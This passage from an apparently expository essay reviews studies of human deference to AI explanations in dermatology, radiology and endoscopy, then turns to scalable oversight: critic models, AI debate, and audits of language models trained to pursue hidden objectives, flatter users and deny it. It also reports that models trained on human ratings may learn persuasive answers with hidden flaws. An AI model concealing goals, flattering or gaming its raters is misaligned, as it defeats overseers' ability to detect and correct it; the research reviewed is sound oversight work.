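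A doctor can't run such tests on one patient. She might try correcting the concepts, but even accurate corrections can make a right diagnosis wrong. If the lesion in the second photograph is harmless and she correctly confirms both signs, the model raises both scores to 1, the sum becomes 2 and the diagnosis changes to "melanoma".

### The defense of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are almost never complete. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model that uses only the list will have trouble with reptiles. Developers can let the model use other information from the image or accept more errors.

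Adding unnamed values to a concept model can make it much more accurate. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, a strict bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds. A second model, with the same concepts and 500 additional unnamed values, identified 73.3% and detected the concepts almost as accurately. Espinosa Zarlenga had trained the second model to predict well even after someone set all its concepts to their true values. The two models' predictors gave the most weight to nearly the same concepts, sharing an average of 4.3 of their top five.

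He calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts lack and stays separate from them, so that a user can correct a concept without disturbing the rest. An explanation from such a model is partial, but so are many explanations from experts. If two explanations are both partial, he sees no reason to prefer the one from the less accurate model.

This argument is good for a user who mostly follows the model, but weaker for one whose job is to catch its errors. The bird model with unnamed values is 26 points more accurate because it uses information that isn't on the list, and users can't check that information when it causes an error. The strict model is wrong about more than half the birds, but only its concept scores affect its answer, so the list shows everything the answer depends on if those scores don't leak extra information. He also accepts that models may pick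 up misleading cues, though he regards this as a problem with neural networks in general.

He later co-wrote *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which proves that correcting a concept can increase a model's error by any amount, even if the model meets his conditions for benign leakage. The predictor learns from the concepts and the unnamed values together, including the encoder's usual mistakes, so a correction can create a combination that did not appear in training.

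They tested this on birds with 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. The models were trained as Espinosa Zarlenga had recommended, and correcting all 50 concepts improved their predictions slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. A new training method that penalizes such steps reduced this to 51.4% with almost no change in accuracy.

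The increases in error were mostly small, and they are averages over many birds. Still, few users would correct all 50 concepts. A doctor who corrects two or three and sees the diagnosis change would naturally assume the new one is better, but these results don't justify that assumption.

### Cues that nobody thought to look for

The ink mark in the example is a spurious cue, something that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations expose such cues. The researchers trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In one set of hand x-rays, for example, the tag appeared on every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as defective if adding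 the cue to other images made it switch more than 85% of them to the linked category.

They then compared explanations of defective and normal models. One method used concept activation vectors to measure how strongly each concept affected a prediction. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts. When they included only ordinary clinical concepts, a statistical test found no difference between the defective and normal models. The method did not reliably detect the blur even when they tested for it directly.

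Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag even in normal models that didn't use it, so a doctor could reject a sound model because of them.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for defective models was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw one but were not warned about spurious cues. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The median was 2 only among people who were both warned and shown explanations from the concept method.

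*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. But Adebayo and colleagues could compare each defective model with a normal one, and even then the clinical concepts showed nothing unusual. A doctor can't make that comparison, because she has only one model and has never seen what its explanations would look like if it worked properly.

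These concept activation vectors describe an already trained network, so the hospital tag could affect its prediction without affecting any concept on the list. In a strict bottleneck model, a tag can affect the prediction only through the concept scores. A doctor can notice if the tag makes the model detect a sign that isn't there, but not if it changes the scores without changing which signs appear on the screen, as the ink did.

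### Errors a list can reveal and errors it hides

How much a list of concepts can help therefore depends on where the model went wrong.

| Source of the wrong prediction | What the list looks like | Can the expert notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The model detected a sign that isn't there | It contains a false claim | Yes, if she checks that sign |
| The model missed a sign | It omits the sign or marks it absent | Only if she searches the image herself |
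| The signs are real but the predictor draws the wrong conclusion | Every claim is true | Only if she makes her own diagnosis |
| Something important isn't among the concepts | Every claim may be true | Only if she knows what is missing |
| Other information leaked through the scores | Every claim may be true | Almost never from a single case |

Concepts expose the first kind of error best. It is also a revealing case in Kayser and colleagues' sense, if the model rarely detects false signs when its prediction is right. The last three kinds are usually misleading cases. In those cases, an expert who carefully checks every claim will find them all true, and may trust the wrong diagnosis more than if she had seen no list.

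To estimate in advance how many errors a model's list of concepts could reveal, developers can replace the detected concepts with the true ones and count how many errors disappear. All of them disappeared for Bogani and colleagues' bird model, but few did for their email model. The estimate is an upper limit because someone still has to spot the false concept. If accuracy falls after the replacement, the model was probably using leaked information, and its list is a poor guide to its predictions.

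## Whether expertise protects

It seems natural to expect experts to resist a persuasive wrong explanation better than lay people do. When a wrong diagnosis comes with a list of true concepts, a dermatologist may still know enough to reject it, while a lay person has little to go on besides the list.

Expertise can mean skill at diagnosing the disease, knowing what an "irregular border" is and how to recognize one, or knowing which cases a particular model tends to get wrong. A person can have one kind without the others. A medical student may be able to define an irregular border but still misdiagnose most rashes, and an excellent dermatologist may know nothing about the software she uses.

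### The same explanations for lay people and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested four kinds of AI assistance on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale.

The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus, and the AI was right about 10 of them. The rationales they read were much like a list of concepts. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, received each photograph with the AI's diagnosis and listed reasons for the diagnosis. It was instructed to follow the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that includes asymmetry, an irregular border and multiple colors. The AI had already made the diagnosis, so these reasons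 played no part in it.

The table shows how much each kind of assistance changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Assistance | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly make people defer. Rationales still gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the diagnosis alone, because the AI was right 83% of the time. If these effects stayed the same, the diagnosis alone would be better if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

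The rationales described ambiguous features as clearly present more often than they described signs that weren't there, which was rare. For example, the AI called one harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, with the rationale that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". All the lay people knew what asymmetry meant, because they had studied the ABCDE rule and tried two practice questions before they began, but this wasn't enough to protect them from being misled.

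The physicians had a harder task. They looked at photographs of 34 possible skin conditions and typed up to three diagnoses for each, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Wrong advice changed the accuracy of their first diagnosis by about 2 points at most, whatever explanation came with it. Overall, the AI raised their accuracy by 25.8 points when they saw only its diagnosis and by 17.7 points when they also saw a rationale, but the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

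The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same figures from the published version for rationales and for the diagnosis alone. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu thinks clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training. Lay people, in Xu's view, use the same explanations to form their initial opinion.

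### How much the physicians had to lose

The physicians' results are weak evidence for this interpretation. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong.

Wrong advice can lower accuracy only by overturning right answers. If h is people's accuracy without help and s is the share of right answers they keep when they see wrong advice, then

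loss = h(1 − s).

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without help. If that rate also holds for the photographs the AI got wrong, a loss of 21.1 points means that those who read rationales kept about 70% of their right answers. Physicians made roughly 96 decisions with wrong advice under each kind of assistance, and would have been right on about 11 of them without help. If they had been as easily misled as lay people, they would have lost about three of those 11, a drop of only about 3.5 points, which would be hard to distinguish from no loss.

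Accuracy also can't show when a physician has deferred completely by replacing her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, because her score stays the same.

The physicians seem to have been cautious about the AI's advice even when it was right. With its help, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60%. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, so they can't have ranked its diagnosis first in much more than two-fifths of the cases where it was right.

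Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This removes the difference in tasks, but one of the main comparisons has a similar flaw. The researchers called participants deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians.

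But each person saw only two or three cases with wrong advice. Someone who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has about a 74% chance of getting all of them wrong and being counted as deferential. If that person were right 8% of the time, the chance would be 81%. A small difference in skill could therefore produce the whole gap, even if students and physicians were equally willing to follow the AI.

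The rationales did help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. That could be useful in primary care, where a doctor who is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

### Physicians who saw the advice first

Half of the participants judged each image before they saw the AI's advice. The other half saw the advice immediately and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Among physicians who read rationales, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first, a larger increase than with any other kind of assistance. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

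*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary of the published version by Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, also reports "particularly strong deference" among physicians who saw rationales first, but gives no number. The finding fits the argument for having doctors judge first, but it rests on very few people. The 153 physicians were split among eight groups of about 19, so a 19-point difference is fewer than four physicians. Seeing rationales first also made no significant difference to the accuracy of anyone's final answers.

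### Radiologists and other physicians

A better test of expertise would use a task that both groups can do reasonably well. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest x-rays. Each x-ray came with advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from an AI.

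Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality than the supposed human advice, but its source made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Their accuracy was 40.1 points lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right, compared with 37.5 points lower for the other physicians, so expertise gave no protection by this measure.

Radiologists appear to have done better than the other physicians when the advice was wrong. Among radiologists, 27.5% got both x-rays wrong and 28.3% got both right, compared with 41.7% and 17.3% of the other physicians.

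| Physicians | Right diagnosis when the advice was right | Right diagnosis when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | about 90% | about 50% |
| Internal or emergency medicine | about 75% | about 38% |

The radiologists did better in both columns. If we count every wrong diagnosis after wrong advice as acceptance, their d′ was about 1.3, compared with 0.4 for the other physicians. They were therefore much better at telling right advice from wrong, though they still made the wrong diagnosis half the time when the advice was wrong. These d′ values are uncertain because a physician could have rejected the advice and then made a different mistake. Nobody worked without advice, so we also can't tell how many of these mistakes the advice caused.

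In 2024, other researchers reused the eight cases to compare two kinds of explanation with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Some saw boxes around the regions of the x-ray that supported the advice, while others saw a typical x-ray of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw a typical x-ray. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians agreed with the advice more quickly when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong.

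Expertise changed how physicians responded to correct advice. The boxes helped radiologists only when the AI reported low confidence, and helped the other physicians only when it reported high confidence. Radiologists also saw a much larger difference in usefulness between correct and incorrect advice than the other physicians did. Gaube and colleagues had found the same pattern in ratings of quality.

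Radiologists can recognize poor advice to some extent, but they don't always act on it. In the 2024 experiment, physicians gave the right diagnosis in only about a quarter of the cases with wrong advice. In the 2021 experiment, which didn't show boxes or typical x-rays, physicians were right in about 44% of such cases. The explanations may have made physicians more likely to follow wrong advice, but the two experiments had different participants and procedures, and neither compared advice with and without explanations.

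In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared how much explanations helped radiologists and less expert physicians, but only when the advice was correct. Marking the relevant area on the x-ray raised accuracy by 5.7 points among physicians in internal or emergency medicine and by 3.4 points among radiologists, though the radiologists' gain was not statistically significant. The less expert physicians may have gained more because the marks showed them something they would have missed. But simply deferring to the advice would also have raised their scores, since the advice was always correct.

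### Specialists and persuasive rationales

A study from Seoul National University Hospital tested how well expertise protects readers against wrong arguments of varying quality. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers interpreted 100 chest imaging cases with help from one of two language models. GPT-5 received a radiologist's written description of each case and was right 76% of the time. GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right 27% of the time.

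Readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (an odds ratio of 0.54), but a better rationale raised those odds by 71%. If a less expert reader accepts half of all wrong suggestions, a more expert reader would accept about 35%, or about 48% with a better rationale. A better rationale could therefore cancel most of the protection from expertise, assuming that the two ratios describe comparable steps in expertise and rationale quality.

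The model misdiagnosed one patient's chest wall tumor as a synovial sarcoma. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. Better rationales also made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, so they again increased acceptance whether the suggestions were right or wrong. But there were only ten readers, so the apparent effect of expertise may partly reflect other differences between them.

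The form of an explanation also matters to experienced experts. Spitzer and colleagues studied 101 radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and the format of GPT-4's answer strongly affected how often the radiologists followed its wrong diagnoses.

In mammography, experienced readers follow wrong AI advice less often than inexperienced ones, but in one small study heat maps made a larger difference than experience. In the experiment, by Pesapane and colleagues and reported by AuntMinnieEurope, six radiologists read 200 mammograms. When they saw the AI's advice before judging, the two least experienced followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases without heat maps and 20.0% with them. The two most experienced did so in 30.0% of cases without heat maps and about one in six with them.

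This is unusually good evidence that explanations can help, and it suggests they help less experienced radiologists most. But all six radiologists read the same mammograms first without AI, then with its advice, and finally with both the advice and heat maps. By the last session, they had seen every case at least twice and may have learned to distrust the advice, which was deliberately wrong 30% of the time.

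### Experts who reject right advice

An expert who trusts her own judgment may also reject advice that would have corrected her. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists, four of them experts in the condition, judged videos with and without an AI that marked suspicious tissue.

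In 16% of decisions, the AI was right but the endoscopist gave the wrong diagnosis. In nearly all of these, the endoscopist had also been wrong without the AI and didn't change the diagnosis. The counts for each type of decision can be used to compare experts with non-experts.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 71% | 68% |
| Adopted right advice after a wrong diagnosis | 28% (16 of 57) | 38% (70 of 183) |
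| Kept a right diagnosis against wrong advice | 72% (13 of 18) | 71% (37 of 52) |
| Right with AI | 74% | 75% |

The experts were no better than the non-experts at resisting wrong advice and seemed less willing to adopt correct advice. As a result, the non-experts caught up with them. Both groups would have done better by always following the AI, which was right in 85% of these decisions.

Roser and colleagues also found that experts were significantly more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis when the AI agreed with it. They suggest experts were averse to following an algorithm. But the finding rests on only five such changes by experts and six by non-experts, and an endoscopist might change her mind because she watched the video again. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't explain why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

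Dermatology professionals show a similar reluctance in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026). When they were right and the AI's advice was misleading, they kept their answer 85% of the time, compared with 67% for non-experts doing an art task. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. Since the professionals switched to wrong advice about 15% of the time, they were no more willing to switch when the AI was right than when it was wrong. A low rate of following wrong advice doesn't prove that people can recognize it. The two groups' tasks were too different to show that expertise caused the reluctance.

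Experts in more than one field have failed to use correct AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), expert quiz players missed the chance to benefit from an AI in 3.9% of opportunities and let it mislead them in 1.7%. But the more skilled players matched their trust more closely to the AI's performance than the less skilled did, so expertise can make people better at judging advice as well as more reluctant to take it.

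### Which kind of knowledge helps

Skill at the task is the best-supported protection against AI errors. In the 2021 x-ray experiment, radiologists were better than other physicians at accepting right advice and avoiding the mistakes suggested by wrong advice. This is probably because a doctor who can reach the right diagnosis herself can compare it with the AI's answer, even when every sign the AI lists is real. But her skill gives her much less reason to doubt a wrong answer on cases she would get wrong alone, which are the cases where she most needs help.

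The evidence that knowing the concepts protects people is weaker. Medical students know many of the signs that physicians use, but their greater reliance on AI could reflect lower diagnostic skill. The lay people in the melanoma experiment learned the relevant signs, yet rationales that named those signs misled them more than any other explanation. The email readers studied by Bogani and colleagues got both a lesson on the signs of fraud and a display of concepts, so it is unclear which helped. Knowing what a sign means may also be less useful than having seen enough borderline examples to judge whether it is present.

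Some experiments suggest that knowing a model's weaknesses helps. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, wrong advice misled 32.3% of people with prior experience of AI and 40.2% of those without. The experienced group also adopted right advice slightly less often (47.1% compared with 51.0%). These rates give a d′ of about 0.39 with experience and 0.27 without, so the experienced group was mainly more reluctant to take advice and perhaps slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. General experience with AI is also a poor substitute for knowing when a particular model fails.

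Specific information about how an AI fails may help more. The second readers studied by Sossavi and colleagues had seen a summary of the AI's common mistakes, and they corrected its errors more often than a human reader's. People in the study by Adebayo and colleagues were most willing to reject a defective classifier when they had both a warning about misleading cues and a concept-level explanation. Neither study separated the effect of this information from everything else that might have made people suspicious.

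Gaube and colleagues propose that hospitals introduce physicians to a new system by using test cases that show its strengths and weaknesses. A hospital could test this approach by training a randomly chosen half of its radiologists, then showing all of them the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

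## Overseeing systems more capable than the overseer

Some AI systems do work that the people checking it couldn't do themselves. A reviewer may have to approve a large program, a proof or an experimental design from a system that is better than she is at producing all three. AI researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. One proposal is to show the reviewer which concepts are active inside the model, much as a dermatologist sees a list of signs.

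Some findings from medicine should also hold for more capable systems because they concern people rather than images. Busy people accept advice to save effort. They are better at checking a claim on the screen than at noticing what the system left out, and they are more likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with persuasive reasons.

But clinicians also have advantages that a reviewer of a more capable system may lack:

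- They learned the concepts before the AI existed.
- They are roughly as good at the task as the model.
- A biopsy or follow-up often settles the case later.
- Developers trained the model to match diagnoses, not to win a clinician's approval.

### What happens without each advantage

A dermatologist can reject "black dots" as air bubbles because other dermatologists taught her what black dots look like. She has no such training in the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a language model. Another model usually names these features after they are extracted, and the names may fit badly. The lists can also be very long. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested a tool that returns up to 15 features at each of 32 positions in a text, or up to 480 descriptions per query. The people judging emails and birds had only six concepts to check. A reviewer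 can't use 480 descriptions to catch errors if she can't tell which of them are false.

Skill at the task protects doctors because they can compare the AI's answer with their own. A reviewer much weaker than the AI learns little from that comparison. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the AI is right in 99% of cases, she is right in 70%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in about 30 of 100 cases, and she is right in fewer than one of those. To overrule the AI, she needs further evidence that is more than 42 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Few explanations provide evidence that strong. In the study of dermatology answers with citations, for example, wrong answers were only about 3.6 times as likely as right ones to be unsupported.

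Researchers could count the cancers that radiologists missed because those cancers later appeared in registries. Without such outcomes, nobody can measure how often reviewers accept wrong answers, and the reviewers can't learn from their mistakes. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge research designs, points out that the only way to settle some design choices may be to run both experiments and compare the results. Researchers often plant errors instead, so they know the right answer. But planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones a system makes by itself.

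Developers train many language models partly on human ratings of their answers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that if the raters don't check carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good but have flaws the raters tend to overlook. Its explanations would then be convincing whether the answer was right or wrong, so reviewers would accept more wrong answers. A hospital could create the same problem by retraining its system on the diagnoses its doctors had accepted.

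### When errors become rare

Deference also looks better when the AI is more accurate. Suppose the AI in the earlier example is right in 9,900 of 10,000 cases and the experts' acceptance rates stay the same. By the accuracy formula, explanations raise the experts' accuracy from 84.7% to 91.5%, even though the experts catch 40 of the 100 errors with explanations and 55 without them.

With the explanations, experts accept 693 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. The explanations therefore do net harm only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 46 times as bad as rejecting a right one. When the AI was right 80% of the time, that threshold was 1.9 times.

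With the d′ of 1.16 from that example, an expert who only wants to be right as often as possible would catch about one error in 2,800. For her to catch half of the errors while still maximizing her accuracy, her d′ would have to be

d′ = √(2 ln(p / (1 − p))),

where p is the AI's accuracy. That is 1.7 for an AI that is right 80% of the time, 3.0 at 99% and 3.7 at 99.9%. The radiologists who judged chest x-rays with prepared advice had a d′ of about 1.3, and the clinicians who saw lists of melanoma signs had about 0.5. As systems improve, then, reviewers need to become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, just when the work is getting harder for them to judge.

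Missing a dangerous flaw in a program could be thousands of times worse than a false alarm, so a reviewer looking for such a flaw shouldn't try to maximize average accuracy. She can set a stricter threshold for accepting answers, but with a d′ of 1.16, catching 90 of the 100 errors would also mean rejecting about 5,400 of the 9,900 right answers. Someone would then have to check all of those again.

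### Critiques of a model's work

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to point out flaws in an answer instead of supporting it. They asked people to find flaws in summaries of short texts, with or without the model's critiques. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found more of the flaws that other people had deliberately put in misleading summaries.

Most of the flaws that the assisted group reported came directly from the model's critiques, so the help was limited by what the model wrote down. Even large models seemed able to recognize some bad answers without being able to describe their flaws.

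McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. A critic model based on GPT-4 caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

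Reviewers who started from the critic's comments wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than the critic's, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added new ones. Similarly, the mammogram readers corrected more of a first reader's false alarms than its missed cancers.

The critic also found problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the critiques may have persuaded some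 raters. McAleese and colleagues also found that critics that caught more bugs tended to report more nonexistent ones, so part of the gain may come from reporting problems more readily.

*Tampered ML* tested AI models as reviewers by having each compare two proposals for an experiment that differed only in one planted flaw. Even the leading models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the proposals affected their choices. They favored specific, transparent and conventional designs even when those features contained the flaw. A person who relies on AI critics could therefore miss a flaw because a proposal describes it clearly and in detail. Real reviews are harder than this test because a reviewer rarely has a sound version of the same proposal for comparison.

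### Debates judged by non-experts

Debate is another way to show a reviewer the case against an answer. Two AI models argue for different answers, and a less informed judge picks one. Debate is usually compared with a single adviser, who argues for one answer and may have been told to defend the wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser. A dermatologist reading a model's diagnosis and the signs that support it is also in this position.

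In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), 21 people answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The AI advisers had the text and could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. People were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single adviser that defended the wrong answer about half the time, and 88% when two advisers debated.

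Judges with a single adviser made 74% of their errors because they couldn't get the adviser to reveal the passages that refuted its answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote those passages. A list of concepts has the same weakness as a single adviser if it shows only the signs in favor of a diagnosis. A system could also list the signs against the diagnosis, which looked promising in the pilot study by Bansal and colleagues.

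Khan and colleagues also used AI judges to measure what happens when an adviser becomes better at winning approval. They generated several versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. More persuasive single advisers made the judges less accurate, because the advisers defending wrong answers improved the most. In debates, persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. The AI judges did best with quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. This suggests that a display should point to evidence the reader can check and leave out the commentary.

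The advisers in this experiment had the text, but they weren't necessarily better at reasoning than the judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested something closer to a real gap in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and the human judges were not experts. The five experiments had 507 participants, selected so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

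These results are less encouraging than the 16-point gain suggests. With only two possible answers, chance is 50%, and the debate group started below that. The percentages imply that the group had 92 people, and 92 people guessing at random would match or beat its final score about 9% of the time. The difference between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs without making people reliable judges.

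AI judges without planted beliefs started out much more accurate, but their accuracy didn't consistently improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that compared debate with other forms of oversight across four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

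### Searching a model for hidden behavior

Critics and debaters work with what a model writes, but an auditor can also examine its internals. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal features and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed. Because the successful teams also had the training data, the exercise can't show how much the internal features helped.

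Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested tools separately and on many more models. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and not to admit to it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

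The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. Its success rate was highest, at 58.0%, with a tool that had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or altered the audited model's internal activity helped mainly with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. For that group, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders, the closest of these tools to a list of concepts, helped little with any group.

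Some tools found the right evidence, but the agent still didn't identify the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a tool, failed to separate useful results from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The clinicians whose heat maps highlighted bones outside the lungs may have had the same problem.

Planted behaviors may also make internal tools look better than they are. Training a model on one unusual behavior tends to leave concepts active that are unrelated to the conversation, and an auditor can look for those. Karvonen and colleagues therefore studied behaviors that models had picked up in ordinary training. For example, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in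 1 of 30 attempts.

An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether changes like this would alter a model's behavior. It did no better with any of three tools for reading the model's internal activity than with the conversation alone. Other investigators and settings gave the same result. The tools changed the investigator's predictions, but their output was misleading or lacked the relevant information often enough to cancel the benefit.

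The tools' descriptions usually included both the relevant concept and the behavior, but almost never indicated whether one had caused the other. One tool's descriptions, written in ordinary sentences, included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behavior. A strict concept bottleneck model largely avoids this problem by design.

### Days for one model, seconds for one case

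Even so, concept displays may suit an auditor better than a clinician. The mammogram readers studied by Taib and colleagues typically took about half a minute per case, while an auditor can spend days on one model. She can follow up a suspicious concept with an experiment, as Karvonen and colleagues did by renaming the inputs, and a false lead wastes some of her time but doesn't harm a patient.

She can also compare many cases, which is how researchers discovered that the endoscopy model relied on a green display. Such comparisons can also expose concept leakage. For example, an auditor who suspects that ink marks raise a model's scores can compare the average scores of lesions with and without ink.

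Time spent checking is also easier to justify when an auditor does it in advance. Suppose a fault in a skin-lesion system causes one unnecessary biopsy per 1,000 lesions, and each biopsy is as bad as losing 20 minutes. Guarding against the fault would save a dermatologist the equivalent of about one second per lesion on average. If clinics will use the system on 100,000 lesions, finding the fault beforehand is worth about 33 hours of an auditor's time.

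An audit can't replace checking individual cases, though. It might show that a system overreacts to ink marks, but it won't reveal that a particular harmless mole has two signs of melanoma. The evidence that displays help auditors is also thin. *AuditBench* and the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues both used AI auditors, which may overlook things an experienced person would notice. In both, experimenting with the model's inputs was more informative than reading its internal features.

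### Whether visible reasoning invites deference

Many language models already show users some of their reasoning. Lack and colleagues attribute the resulting deference partly to users' belief that the system is more competent than they are. When the system really is more competent, that belief is partly correct, which makes deference harder to resist. People may also apply the belief too broadly, for instance by assuming that a model that detects pneumonia well can also recognize rarer diseases.

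The experimental evidence for this argument is mixed. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning led radiologists to follow more correct diagnoses but hardly changed how often they followed wrong ones.

AI reviewers can become too suspicious when they see reasoning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. Some recommendations came with no account of how the assistant had chosen them, and others came with increasingly detailed accounts. In the longest accounts, the assistant claimed to have double-checked the requirement in question, even when the recommendation broke it.

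The reviewing models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, however detailed the account was, but they rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew longer. False rejections rose from 58% to 96% in the most affected model and barely changed in the two most capable ones. Labeling each customer review with the restaurant it described greatly reduced false rejections, because the models could then match the evidence to the recommendation.

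In signal detection terms, the accounts mostly shifted the reviewers' threshold, making them less inclined to defer. But the reviewers could always see a customer review that revealed the error, so they never had to rely on the account. Humans reviewing a more capable system often won't have evidence like that, and they may react differently from these models.

### What European law asks of human overseers

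Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly with the tools available. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system.

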